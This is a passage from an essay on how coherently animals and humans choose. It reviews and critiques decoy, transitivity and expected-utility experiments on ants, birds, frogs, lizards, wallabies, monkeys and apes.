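If the account is right, a group can become more coherent by changing how it divides up a decision, even if its members don't improve. The ants in a colony are no cleverer than the ants tested alone. We could still call the colony more capable, since it has far more neurons in total and handles more options, so the result isn't evidence against a link between capability and coherence. But the decoy failed because most ants never saw it, and the extra neurons would not have helped if every ant had compared all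 the nests. The company board from earlier is the opposite case, where three members with consistent preferences produced a cycle by majority vote.

### When recruitment makes a group incoherent

Recruitment is a form of positive feedback, because ants at a nest bring more ants to it. In the model that Nicolis and colleagues applied to slime moulds, this feedback can make a group's preferences change with the number of options, depending on how sharply recruitment to an option rises with the number already there.

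Suppose 60 ants have settled on one option and 40 on another. If newcomers join in proportion to these numbers, 60% of them go to the larger group, and its share stays the same. If they join in proportion to the squares of the numbers (3,600 to 1,600), 69% go to the larger group. Its share then grows, which draws an even higher percentage of later newcomers. The same kind of feedback occurs in a slime mould's tubes.

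Tandem running is close to proportional, and Nicolis and colleagues suggest that this is why *Temnothorax* colonies kept stable preferences when slime moulds did not. They describe proportionality as a rough approximation, because the switch to carrying nestmates at the quorum is much sharper. Colonies that passed the decoy tests could therefore still be incoherent under other conditions.

Strong feedback also has advantages. In the model, a group chooses both fastest and most accurately when feedback is just strong enough for it to commit to one option. Since the strength needed depends on the number of options, a group well suited to choosing among four may do badly with two. More members can also mean stronger feedback, so a larger colony following the same rules will sometimes choose worse than a smaller one. The model also suggests that adding a food source should disturb preferences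 more in species that recruit to food with chemical trails than in tandem runners, because trails produce sharper feedback.

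## How coherent are fish, frogs, lizards, birds, and mammals other than primates?

Among vertebrates other than primates, birds have the longest record of coherence tests. Wild gray jays and hummingbirds have repeatedly chosen incoherently, while European starlings have passed most of their tests, at least when researchers controlled how much the birds ate. There are fewer experiments on other vertebrates, and several of the newest are hard to interpret.

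### Gray jays and raisins

The ecologist Tom Waite set up two wire-mesh tubes in a Canadian park and let 12 wild gray jays hop into either one to fetch raisins. The options were one raisin 28 cm inside a tube, two raisins 42 cm inside, and three raisins 56 cm inside. Going deeper presumably felt more dangerous. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options.

| Choice | Average of 12 jays | Range |
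|---|---|---|
| One raisin over two | 71% | 56–86% |
| Two raisins over three | 82% | 72–100% |
| One raisin over three | 48% | 32–60% |

Every jay took one raisin over two, and two over three, in more than half of its visits. Consistent jays would have taken one over three at least as often as the weaker of those two preferences, but all 12 failed this test, called moderate stochastic transitivity. Five jays completed a full cycle by taking three raisins over one more often than not, though only three did so by a clear margin. One of the worst failures came from a jay that took one raisin over two in 78% of visits, two over three in all 50, and one over three in 48%. That breaks the triangle inequality, since 0.78 + 1 − 0.48 is 1.30 and the limit is 1. In the reanalysis described earlier, four of the 12 jays broke the inequality by more than chance could explain.

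Hunger is a poor explanation for this. The jays were storing the raisins in trees, so they weren't filling up on them as the starlings did on their food. Their hoards did grow during the day, and a later experiment found that jays with larger hoards tended to take more risks for food. But Waite ran the three tests in all six possible orders, with two jays for each order, and every jay showed the same pattern.

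Like Shafir's honeybees, the jays may have followed a rule of thumb: take the nearer food unless the other tube holds a lot more. One extra raisin isn't enough, but two sometimes are. Waite also showed that a bird could choose intransitively without any such rule, using a model in which the bird tries to maximize its food intake but makes mistakes. The mistakes it expects to make depend on which pair is on offer, so the value of each option also depends on the pair. With the numbers Waite tried, full violations of transitivity appeared only when mistakes had little effect on the bird's intake.

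### Decoys for hummingbirds

Jays also violated regularity when Shafir and colleagues gave them a decoy. The same year, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (*Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, 2002) tested the effect of a decoy on 16 wild rufous hummingbirds. The birds fed from small wells of sugar water, each with a coloured ring that indicated its contents.

| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Share of visits, two flowers | Share of visits, three flowers |
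|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 15 µl | 40% | 41% | 26% |
| Large | 45 µl | 30% | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 µl | 35% | | 17% |

The decoy was worse than the sweet flower in both respects, but sweeter than the large one. In people, a decoy like this usually makes the option that beats it more popular, so the experimenters expected a shift towards the sweet flower. Instead, the odds of choosing the large flower over the sweet one rose from about 1.4:1 to about 2.1:1 (p = 0.039). This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but on average the birds did not violate regularity, because both flowers lost visits.

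Bateson and colleagues count seven birds as violating regularity, but this is weak evidence because the rises were small. The largest was from 45 visits in 100 to 54, which chance could easily produce, and the smallest was from 61 to 62.

They suggest that the birds paid attention mainly to volume, which varied much more than sweetness did. The decoy was much closer in volume to the sweet flower than to the large one, so it may have taken visits mostly from the sweet flower. They predict that if volume and sweetness varied by similar amounts, hummingbirds might respond to decoys as people do.

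A second experiment supported this prediction. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2003), in *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds*, used the two flowers from the decoy example at the start, one with sweeter nectar and the other with more of it. They added either a decoy that was worse than the first flower in both respects or one that was worse than the second in both. Each decoy made birds favour the flower it was worse than. Because the two decoys shifted preferences in opposite directions, a general effect of having three flowers can't explain the result, but differences in energy intake might, as the starling researchers pointed out.

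The pattern was less neat in later experiments. In *Individual differences in decision making by foraging hummingbirds* (2014), each hummingbird shifted towards one particular flower whichever decoy was present, but the flower varied from bird to bird. Neither energy intake nor the usual decoy effect readily explains this.

Hummingbirds can be inconsistent even when flowers differ in only one respect. Morgan, Hurly and colleagues (2012) varied the sweetness or volume of the nectar, or the length of the flower, in *Context-dependent decisions among options varying in a single dimension*.

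- Adding a medium-sweet flower to a weak and a very sweet one made birds favour the very sweet flower more.
- Adding a weak flower to a medium and a very sweet one made them favour the very sweet flower less.
- Adding a third flower of a different length had no detectable effect.

Morgan and colleagues conclude that no existing theory explains all their results by itself.

### Why starlings do better

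In an earlier hummingbird experiment by Hurly and Oseen, all the flowers held the same amount of nectar on average, but the amount varied more in some than in others. The birds preferred a constant flower to a moderately variable one when they had only those two. When a highly variable flower was also present, they preferred the moderately variable one. Bateson and colleagues report that all four birds tested both ways chose the moderately variable flower more often with three options than with two. This would violate regularity, but four birds is a very small sample.

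Starlings did not make this mistake when the delay before food varied. *The Starling as a Rational Decision-Maker* (Schuck-Paim, 2003) reports that their choices were transitive and regular in several kinds of experiment.

Alex Kacelnik and two colleagues later tested starlings with more options. The birds learned about either five options that differed only in the delay before food, or six that differed only in the chance of getting any. They then chose repeatedly from sets of two or three. Their choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, and adding a third option did not detectably change the relative odds of choosing the other two.

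Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, offer a possible explanation. They found that how quickly a starling responded to each option on its own accurately predicted which it would prefer in a choice. This suggests that starlings choose without comparing the options. Each option may trigger its own response, and the bird takes the option whose response comes first. If the responses don't affect each other, adding a third option can't make either of the original two more likely to be chosen, so regularity holds.

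Training can distort animals' responses. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven starlings chose between two options with the same delay. During training, one had been the better option in its setting, and the other had been the worse option in a different setting. If only the delay mattered, the birds would have been indifferent, but in 70% of choices they picked the option that had been better in its setting, with individual birds ranging from 54% to 85%. The delay also mattered. When both options had been the better one in their settings, the birds chose the one with the shorter delay 80% of the time.

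A starling could therefore choose consistently among options it learned about together, but value them differently if it had learned about them separately. Kacelnik's transitivity test could not have detected such a difference, because each bird learned about all its options in the same experiment.

Starlings also make consistent choices that get them less food. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), starlings preferred a lower chance of food if a signal straight after their choice showed whether food was coming, even though they couldn't use the signal to change the outcome. When the signal came just before the outcome, the strong preference for the lower chance disappeared. In the wild, early information is often useful, since a predator that can tell its prey will escape can give up the chase. The behaviour is wasteful in the laboratory,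 but it doesn't violate transitivity, regularity or IIA, and a bird that always valued early information would be perfectly coherent.

### Frogs choosing mates

Female frogs choose mates without training or food rewards, which avoids two of the problems with experiments on birds. In *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs* (2015), Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played females calls from three simulated males. Females prefer low-pitched calls and quick repetition. According to Science News' *Decoy switches frogs' mating call preference*, caller A was intermediate in pitch and speed, caller B called fastest, and caller C, the decoy, had a low-pitched call but repeated it slowly.

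In *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”* (2015), the economist Paulo Natenzon sets out the results and uses them to argue that the frogs may have been rational.

| Calls played | Chose B | Chose A | Chose C | Number of females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 63% | 37% | | 118 |
| B and C | 69% | | 31% | 90 |
| A and C | | 84% | 16% | 90 |
| All three | 28% | 55% | 17% | 40 |
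| All three, with C out of reach | 39% | 61% | | 79 |

When the frogs chose between two callers at a time, they preferred B to A, A to C, and B to C, so their preferences did not form a cycle. But they chose B over C less often than they chose A over C. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires B to be chosen over C at least as often as A is, because B ranks above A.

The decoy had a much larger effect. Adding C raised A's share from 37% to 55%, which violates regularity and makes A the favourite. When C's call came from a ceiling speaker that no frog could reach (a phantom decoy), A's share rose to 61%. The phantom decoy result is more convincing because it involved more frogs. If each test used a separate group of females, chance would produce a shift that large about once in a thousand experiments, compared with about once in twenty for the reachable decoy.

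As with the slime moulds, pooling females with different fixed rankings can't explain A's rise.

Natenzon's defence of the frogs is that they may have a fixed ranking of males but be unsure which male is which. Suppose a female can tell only that A is better than C. Three rankings remain possible:

- B, A, C
- A, B, C
- A, C, B

If the three rankings are equally likely, A is the best male in two of them, so the female should choose him. This also holds when C is out of reach, because A still beats B in two of the three rankings. The data fit the assumption that A and C are easy to compare, since females chose the worse caller in only 16% of trials between A and C, compared with 37% between A and B.

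On this account, the frogs' underlying preferences are coherent, and they violate regularity because they use the decoy as evidence. This is plausible, but it requires females to treat the callers as random draws from the same population and to combine the evidence correctly. It would also be hard to distinguish from the usual decoy effect, because both predict a shift towards whichever male clearly beats the decoy. Letting females listen for longer could separate the two explanations, since the decoy should then matter less if the problem is uncertainty.

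In UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* (2015), Lea suggests that a female who has to choose quickly, with predators nearby, might do better than chance by using a simpler rule, which is to avoid the most extreme option.

### Zebrafish and bearded dragons

Zebrafish often prefer to join the larger of two groups, or shoals. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and Order of Presentation Influence the Decoy Effect*, tested whether a lone fish would act as a decoy when zebrafish chose between groups of four and two, or six and three. When the fish on display were female, the results depended on the sex of the fish being tested and on which test came first:

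- Females preferred the larger group at first but lost this preference when the lone fish appeared in their second test.
- Males preferred the larger group only if they had already taken part in a test with the lone fish.

The experimenters then repeated part of the experiment with male fish on display, in groups of four and two. This time, females had no initial preference for the larger group, and the lone fish had no detectable effect on males.

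These results are weak evidence of incoherence. The females' preference could have faded because they found the second test less interesting, regardless of what it contained. Testing two sexes, two pairs of groups and two orders also made a chance result more likely.

A second zebrafish study found no decoy effect, though one seemed more likely because the design was close to the standard human experiment, with two features to trade off and two equally attractive options. In *Sex-specific weighting of shoal size and movement speed*, Singh, Mathew and colleagues used moving dots copied from real shoals, so they could vary the number of fish and their speed separately. Both sexes were indifferent between four slow fish and two fast ones. The researchers tested four decoys on males, the only sex that responded to both features, and none of the decoys changed the males' preference.

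Bearded dragons did respond to a decoy. In *Phantom decoys cause irrational choice in lizards*, Szabo, Behrmann and colleagues identified each lizard's two favourite vegetables, then increased the amount of the second favourite until the lizard chose each about equally often. The phantom decoy was four pieces of the favourite, visible but out of reach under a transparent dish. Of the 20 lizards, 12 reached this stage, and each had six trials with the decoy.

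Nine lizards shifted towards the second favourite and three towards the favourite. In the study's statistical model, the odds of choosing the favourite were about three times as high before the phantom appeared as afterwards, though the data are compatible with a ratio from 1.3 to 9.

Szabo and colleagues emphasise that all 12 lizards changed their behaviour. But a lizard that was still indifferent would split its six choices evenly only 31% of the time, so we should expect most of them to change by chance. The direction of the shift is better evidence. Nine lizards shifted one way and three the other, although chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The model provides stronger evidence because it uses every choice.

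However, the test with the phantom always came last. By then the lizards had eaten their favourite vegetable many times, and some may have grown tired of it. Removing the phantom and checking whether the lizards became indifferent again would have addressed this.

### Mice, cats, dogs and wallabies

Rivalan and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a non-primate mammal, using mice that lived together in a cage with four water dispensers. The dispensers recognised each mouse by a tag and gave it its own rewards. On some nights they differed only in how much water they gave, from 0 to 22 microlitres, and on others only in how often they gave any, from never to 80% of visits. Mice averaged 585 visits a session, and the experimenters ignored the first 250 to give them time to learn.

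The 15 mice showed no significant violation of transitivity, even in its strong form. To test IIA, the experimenters compared nights when two dispensers were empty with nights when those two gave a poor reward. The poor rewards did not significantly change the mice's choices between the better dispensers in any of eight comparisons, and every mouse satisfied regularity.

These mice were consistent, but their task was easy, because a mouse that likes more water can rank 22, 19, 14 and 6 microlitres without making any trade-offs. Rivalan and colleagues argue that animals normally choose coherently when researchers control what they know and how hungry or thirsty they are. Their experiment supports this for rewards that differ in only one respect, and they leave more complicated rewards for later work.

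The evidence from pets is less detailed. Szabo and colleagues describe an experiment in which cats shifted from fish to chicken when the experimenters added better chicken that the cats couldn't have. Jackson and Roberts reported in 2021 that dogs violated independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) when choosing food.

In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) ran the test on free-ranging swamp wallabies in an Australian forest. They offered the wallabies a sugary food and a food with less sugar but more nitrogen, a nutrient that plant-eaters often lack. The wallabies had shown no clear preference between the two. A third food, the phantom, had as much sugar as the nitrogen-rich food and 2.8 times as much nitrogen. For two days the wallabies could eat all three foods, and on the third day a mesh lid covered the phantom.

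Across all visits, the treatment had no significant effect on which of the two original foods a wallaby ate first (p = 0.28). Jarvis and colleagues then compared choices at the same feeding plot with and without the phantom, assuming that the same wallaby, or a small group, kept returning. Wallabies were more likely to switch foods when the phantom was present at plots where one had eaten the nitrogen-rich food without it than at plots where one had eaten the sugary food (p = 0.044). The researchers concluded that the phantom pushed wallabies towards the sugary food.

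This doesn't follow, because a stable preference could produce the same result. Suppose wallabies ignore the phantom and always have a 65% chance of picking the sugary food. They will then switch 65% of the time at plots where they first picked the nitrogen-rich food, but only 35% of the time where they first picked the sugary food. A better test would compare the number of switches in each direction.

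More surprisingly, when all three foods were available, wallabies chose the best food in only 8 of 32 visits, although they preferred it to each of the others in pairs, both before and after the main experiment. If they had chosen it over each of the others in 70% of paired choices, then under IIA they should have chosen it in about 54% of these visits, not 25%. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three foods in a forest full of smells were too much for wallabies to process. The containers were also only 30 cm apart, so the wallabies may have had trouble telling which smell came from which container.

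### When do decoys work?

Animals seem to choose more consistently when options differ in only one respect, though there are exceptions. The jays' rule of thumb could produce a cycle because it involved weighing food against danger, a kind of trade-off that a mouse choosing between amounts of water doesn't face. But hummingbirds were inconsistent even when options differed only in sweetness, while male zebrafish ignored decoys that differed in both number and speed. Starlings also showed no detectable decoy effect when options differed in both amount and delay, once the experimenters had equalized how much the birds ate.

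Hunger clearly affects starlings' choices, and it may explain some of the hummingbird results. It can't explain the frogs' choices, because they chose between calls and got nothing to eat. It also doesn't easily explain the jays' choices, which followed the same pattern whatever order the tests came in.

Phantom decoys provide cleaner evidence than real ones, but they haven't shifted choices in a consistent direction. In frogs and cats, the phantom increased choices of the option most similar to it. In most of the bearded dragons, it reduced them. Human experiments have found shifts in both directions, and the lizard and wallaby researchers did not predict a direction. If a shift in either direction counts as a decoy effect, a chance drift in preferences is more likely to be mistaken for one.

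Frogs are the only animals here that were choosing mates, so we can't tell whether mate choice is generally less coherent than food choice. We might expect natural selection to have made mate choice more consistent, because it affects an animal's reproduction more than choosing one raisin or flower does. Decoy experiments are a poor test of this because researchers usually make the two main options nearly equal, so an animal loses little by switching between them. The hummingbirds in the 2002 experiment still ranked the three flowers, on average, by how quickly they supplied energy. Testing whether large losses prevent incoherence would require making one option clearly better and checking whether a decoy can still draw animals away from it.

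## How coherent are monkeys and apes?

Monkeys have passed some of the strictest tests of coherence, yet a piece of food they can't reach can change which of two other foods they choose. These results come from two kinds of experiment. Psychologists have tested monkeys and apes for biases found in humans, mostly by adding decoys to simple choices. Neuroscientists at Cambridge have trained a few rhesus monkeys for months to choose between options that differ in the amount and probability of juice. They hope to find brain cells that track utility, and first need to know whether monkeys choose as if they assigned utilities to the options.

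### Decoys for monkeys

Parrish, Evans and Beran showed seven rhesus monkeys two rectangles, one tall and one wide, and gave them food for picking the larger. When a third, smaller rectangle was added, the monkeys did better if it had the same orientation as the larger rectangle and worse if it had the same orientation as the smaller of the original two, according to *Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)* (Marini, Boschetti and colleagues, 2022). People make similar mistakes. We can learn little about preferences from this bias in judging size, because the monkeys presumably wanted the same food throughout.

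Rhesus monkeys showed no decoy effect when the choice depended on what they liked. In *Exploring decoy effects on computerized task preferences in rhesus monkeys* (Parrish, Afrifa and Beran, 2018), seven monkeys picked an icon to start one of two computer tasks. Adding a decoy, a slower version of one task, did not change which of the original two they preferred. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they chose an analysis to suit the result.

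Cohen and Santos also found no decoy effect when seven capuchin monkeys chose between foods. Marini and colleagues think this was because nobody had first measured how much each monkey liked each option. A monkey that strongly prefers one food will take it with or without a decoy. Watzek and Brosnan did measure these preferences for 13 capuchins, and a decoy made the monkeys about twice as likely to choose the food it resembled.

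In 2022, Marini and colleagues tested 14 capuchins in a similar way. Each monkey chose between two pieces of its favourite food and a larger amount of a food it liked less. The experimenters set the larger amount either above or below the point where the monkey's preference switched. Adding a single piece of the favourite food as a decoy increased the odds of choosing the two pieces by a factor of about 1.6. This effect disappeared when the monkeys had to choose within 90% of their usual response time, which suggests that they need time to compare the options.

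A decoy made of the less-liked food also pushed monkeys towards their favourite, the opposite of the usual effect. Only six monkeys provided usable data for this, because for most of the others the decoy was clearly worse than both original options. Both decoys moved choices in the same direction, and the two-option trials all came first, so some of the change could be a general drift towards the favourite. But drift can't easily explain why the time limit mattered, because half the monkeys had the limit first and half had it second.

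### Food out of reach

The next experiment dealt with this problem by mixing all kinds of trial in every session. Marini, Colaiuda and colleagues (2024), in *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making*, tested 12 capuchins with decoys that had one piece fewer or one piece more than their target. They put all the larger decoys and some of the smaller ones behind a transparent panel, so the monkeys could see them but not take them.

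With no decoy, the monkeys chose their favourite food 58% of the time on average. The table gives this percentage for each kind of decoy.

| Decoy | Made of the favourite food | Made of the less-liked food |
|---|---|---|
| One piece less than the target, within reach | 69% | 26% |
| One piece less than the target, out of reach | 77% | 25% |
| One piece more than the target, out of reach | 83% | 26% |

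These effects are large. Placing a small pile of the less-liked food behind a panel raised that food's share from 42% to 75%, a clear violation of regularity. With both of the smaller, out-of-reach decoys, all 12 monkeys shifted their choices in the expected direction. Five of the six changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the exception was the rise from 58% to 69%.

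Part of this may be due to how the food was laid out. The experimenters always put the decoy next to its target, so one side of the tray held more of that food. A monkey that just moved towards the bigger display would produce the same results without comparing any options. Separating the decoy from its target would test this.

In *Learning From Mistakes* (Watzek, 2020), capuchins also responded less to an ordinary decoy than to a better food they could see but not reach. Watzek warns that small details, such as how much a monkey likes each option at the start, can change the size of a bias. Because the experiments on capuchins and rhesus monkeys used different tasks, it is risky to conclude that capuchins are less coherent.

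### Apes choosing fruit

In *Disentangling Great Apes' Decoy-Effect Bias in a Food Choice Task*, Sánchez-Amaro, Altınok and colleagues (2019) tested 14 chimpanzees, eight orangutans, seven bonobos and three gorillas. The apes chose between a grape and a slice of banana, with either half a grape or half a slice of banana as a decoy. Each ape had 12 trials with each decoy.

The researchers left out four apes whose preferences changed significantly during the experiment, and found no significant decoy effect in the other 28. They suggest that people may respond to decoys because they want to be able to justify their choices to others, which apes are not known to do. They also admit that the apes' preferences may have been too unstable for the test to work.

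The apes' choices were somewhat unstable. They chose the grape over the banana in 61% of trials when those were the only options, but chose it in 79% when a slice of carrot was added as a decoy, which was not supposed to favour either fruit. However, the two-option trials took place in the first three sessions and the decoy trials came later, so the apes may have grown fonder of grapes in the meantime. Comparing the two sets of trials is therefore an unreliable way to measure the decoy's effect.

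A better comparison is between the two decoys, which the apes met in the same set of sessions. The researchers compared each decoy only with the carrot, but their table of individual choices lets us compare the decoys with each other. Counting only choices of the whole grape or the whole slice of banana, the 28 apes chose banana about 27% of the time with the half banana present and 17% with the half grape. Twenty apes chose banana relatively more often with the half banana, four chose it relatively less often, and four showed no difference. If the decoys had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once or twice in a thousand experiments.

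This looks like a modest decoy effect, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The evidence is weaker than a planned test would provide, because the data could be divided up in several ways and many of the apes differed by a single choice. But the experiment is not good evidence that apes ignore decoys.

### Trading one juice for another

The Cambridge experiments start from a different question. They ask whether a monkey's choices fit a utility function, and if so, which one.

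Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz studied how coherently monkeys choose between bundles of two juices. Suppose, with invented amounts, that a monkey is offered 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.2 ml of mango, or 0.1 ml of blackcurrant with 0.5 ml of mango, and chooses each equally often. For this monkey, 0.2 ml of blackcurrant is worth 0.3 ml of mango, at least around these amounts. Connecting many equally attractive bundles gives an "indifference curve". If the monkey has a consistent ranking and always prefers more juice, two different curves can't cross. If they did, the bundle at the crossing would be exactly as good as every bundle on both curves, even though some bundles on one curve would contain more of both juices than some on the other.

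*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* describes the method with two monkeys. In most trials the monkeys chose between a fixed bundle and one that varied, and in some tests they chose among three bundles. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues report that monkeys can satisfy IIA in such choices, and think long practice may be the reason. As in the worms' GARP experiment, the animals had to give up some of one good to get more of the other, but here each monkey made choices throughout the range.

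### From amounts to gambles

To test the continuity axiom, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues had four monkeys choose between a medium-sized reward and a gamble between a larger and a smaller one. The monkeys first spent several months learning symbols for the amount and probability of juice. The experimenters then varied the chance of the larger reward in steps of ten percentage points.

A monkey passed if it clearly preferred the middling reward at one probability and the gamble at another, and chose the gamble more often as the gamble's odds improved. It must then be indifferent between the two at some probability in between. All four monkeys passed. Two of them went on to choices in which the middling reward was itself a gamble, and then to choices in which all three rewards were gambles. Both monkeys passed those tests too.

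These results rule out the possibility that the monkeys looked only at the size of the reward and used probability just to break ties. They can't show that continuity holds exactly, because that would require testing infinitely small differences in probability. The axiom is also fairly easy to satisfy when the worst outcome is little or no juice. A monkey might refuse even a tiny risk of meeting a leopard, but no experiment tested that.

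### An independence test with numbers

The independence axiom is harder to satisfy. Researchers had tested it on rats, but it was unclear whether the rats had learned the gambles well enough. In 2022, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested three rhesus monkeys, each trained on more than 10,000 trials. Half of the tests had the following form, shown here with example probabilities.

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of 0.25 ml | Chance of 0.5 ml |
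|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| D | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The monkey chooses between A and B, and in other trials between C and D. A and B both include a 50% chance of 0.25 ml. If we replace that with a 50% chance of nothing, A becomes C and B becomes D. With the utility of no juice set at zero, a monkey that maximizes expected utility prefers A to B if

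u(0.25) > 0.5 × u(0.25) + 0.2 × u(0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 × u(0.25) from both sides gives

0.5 × u(0.25) > 0.2 × u(0.5)

which is exactly the condition for preferring C to D. The monkey should therefore favour A and C, or B and D. The reversal that Allais made famous in people is A and D, and the reverse pattern is B and C.

Each monkey took 18 tests of this form and another 18 in which the experimenters multiplied all the chances of winning by the same fraction, as in the earlier example of a sure 0.25 ml against an 80% chance of 0.5 ml. The monkeys reversed a clear preference in nine of the 108 tests, or 8%. Eight of the nine reversals came from one animal, and all eight were of the reverse type, B and C.

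Milder changes, in which a monkey favoured an option more or less strongly, were much more common and were significant in 50 of the 108 tests (46%). But this figure overstates the violations. Multiplying the chances of winning by a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so a monkey that maximizes expected utility but sometimes makes mistakes will choose less consistently in the second pair. The tests with gambles like those in the table don't have this problem, because the difference in expected utility stays the same.

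| Monkey | Significant changes in 18 tests | Towards C | Towards D | Largest change towards C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 51 points |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 33 points |
| C | 8 | 6 | 2 | 25 points |

The last column is in percentage points. In one test, for example, Monkey A chose the smaller, likelier reward 51 points more often in the second pair of gambles than in the first. The monkeys violated independence in 22 of these 54 tests (41%), and 17 of the 22 violations were in the opposite direction to Allais's.

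That direction may depend on the gambles. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) ran about 42,000 more trials with two monkeys and found significant violations in both directions. The two monkeys also differed from each other. Judging by their names, Tigger and Aragorn, both seem to have taken part in the 2022 experiment, so this was not an independent replication.

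### Weighted probabilities

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues explain the violations with cumulative prospect theory, in which the chooser distorts probabilities before combining them with utilities. If w is the weight given to a probability, and no juice again has a utility of zero, a gamble with probability p of 0.25 ml and q of 0.5 ml is worth

u(0.25) × [w(p + q) − w(q)] + u(0.5) × w(q)

The model fitted to monkey A shows how this can produce a reversal. Its utility was almost proportional to the amount of juice, so if 0.5 ml is worth 1, then 0.25 ml is worth about 0.5. By the fitted formula, it treated a 20% chance as 36%, a 50% chance as 81% and a 70% chance as 94%. The gambles in the example then have these values:

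- A is worth 0.50.
- B is worth 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.36) + 0.36 = 0.65.
- C is worth 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.40.
- D is worth 0.36.

The model predicts B and C, the reverse pattern. B carries a 30% risk of getting nothing, but these weights treat that risk as if it were only 6%, so it hardly deters the monkey. B yields 0.225 ml on average, so a monkey that mistakenly chooses it over a certain 0.25 ml gets only 10% less juice on average.

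Expected utility was still a good approximation. The researchers compared models using a score that is lower for models that fit better and have fewer parameters. Replacing amounts of juice with utilities lowered the score by 55, 26 and 101 points in the three monkeys. Adding probability weights lowered it by only another 9, 4 and 5 points. The weighted model also predicted choices between new gambles better in two monkeys and about equally well in the third.

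*Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* estimated each monkey's utility for juice twice, once from choices between gambles and safe rewards and once from choices without risk. If a monkey had a single utility for each amount of juice, the two estimates should have matched. Including probability weights in the model made the estimates more alike, but they still differed significantly.

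### Why the results differ

The two sets of studies mostly test different conditions, since the continuity and independence tests offer only two options at a time. The only substantial overlap is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which rhesus monkeys satisfied with bundles of juice and capuchins violated with food.

The experiments also measure failure differently. A monkey passed the continuity tests if it favoured one option at one probability and the other option at another. Decoy experiments count any shift in how often the animal chooses each option as a failure, and they begin near indifference, where shifts are easiest to produce. The Cambridge researchers found such shifts in about two fifths of the clearest independence tests, so their monkeys look much less coherent by this standard than by the number of outright reversals.

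Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that practice kept the reversals rare. This is plausible, since a monkey that has seen thousands of gambles is less likely to misread one. But of the three monkeys, the only one with no reversals was also the only one that had not been in earlier experiments, though it too had more than 10,000 training trials. The capuchins' decoy effects didn't fade with practice, and over ten sessions they grew significantly in four of the six conditions. Practice may help an animal learn what each option contains without making it ignore irrelevant options.

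The kind of reward probably matters too. The Cambridge monkeys chose between amounts of juice, shown by symbols that always meant the same thing, while the capuchins and apes chose between real pieces of different foods, whose appeal can change from day to day. Each Cambridge experiment had only two to four monkeys, so we don't know how much other rhesus monkeys would vary.

### How close do monkeys come to expected utility?

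A monkey that followed the weighted formula exactly would give each gamble a single value, so its preferences would be complete, transitive and continuous, and would violate only independence. The trained rhesus monkeys roughly fit this description. They trade the amount of juice against its probability in an orderly way, and the fitted model predicts many of their choices between gambles that weren't used to fit it.

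The fitted weights predict how the monkeys violate independence, but a monkey that violates it is still not maximizing expected utility. These experiments tested capuchins and great apes only with decoys, so they don't show whether apes, which can solve a wider range of problems than rhesus monkeys, would satisfy independence more often.

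## Are humans more coherent than other animals?

Humans can solve a wider range of problems than any other animal, so if capability makes preferences coherent, humans should be the most coherent animals. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that humans are sometimes less coherent than other animals. In his view, other animals largely satisfy the axioms of rational choice, and people violate these axioms because a complex mind makes them harder to follow.

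### What a complex mind adds to a choice

Stanovich gives three reasons why people's choices can be less consistent than other animals'. One is that people take in more of the situation around a choice. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, because taking the last apple would be rude, but takes an apple when the basket holds equal numbers of each. An experimenter who recorded only the fruit would conclude that the guest's preferences are inconsistent. A monkey that ignored manners would take the same fruit both times.

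People also respond to what things stand for. Suppose a widow refuses every bet that stakes her wedding ring against money, however large the prize and however small the chance of losing. She prefers the ring with the prize to the ring alone, and the ring alone to no ring, so her refusal violates continuity, which requires her to accept the bet once the chance of losing is small enough. She might freely bet an identical ring that meant nothing to her.

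Finally, people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking, but wish that he preferred not smoking. If S stands for smoking,

S ≻ not S

(not S ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ not S)

A smoker may want to smoke now but wish he preferred not to. He may buy cigarettes on Monday, throw them away on Tuesday and buy more on Wednesday. An animal that never evaluates its own desires doesn't have this struggle. According to Stanovich, further reflection can help, since a smoker who decides he agrees with his wish to change may be more likely to see a doctor or avoid smoky bars.

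Only the smoker is clearly in conflict with himself. The guest's choices are consistent if we count "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", and the widow may have thought carefully about what she would risk. A commenter on lukeprog's *Why humans are sometimes less rational than animals* (2012) suggested that people violate the axioms partly because they are rational, since all three problems come from abilities that humans excel at. But if we redescribe the options whenever someone seems inconsistent, nobody can fail a test, which is Shah's objection again.

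### Do other animals do better?

One result from the ultimatum game seems to favour animals. One player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers because they find them unfair. But in an experiment that Zilhão describes in *Cognition and Rationality*, chimpanzees almost always accepted any offer above zero. According to Scientific American's *Are Chimps More Rational than Humans?*, economists would call these chimpanzees "rational maximizers".

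This is evidence of what chimpanzees want, but not of how coherent their preferences are. Someone who always rejects a fifth of the reward and always accepts half of it has consistent preferences, including one for fairness.

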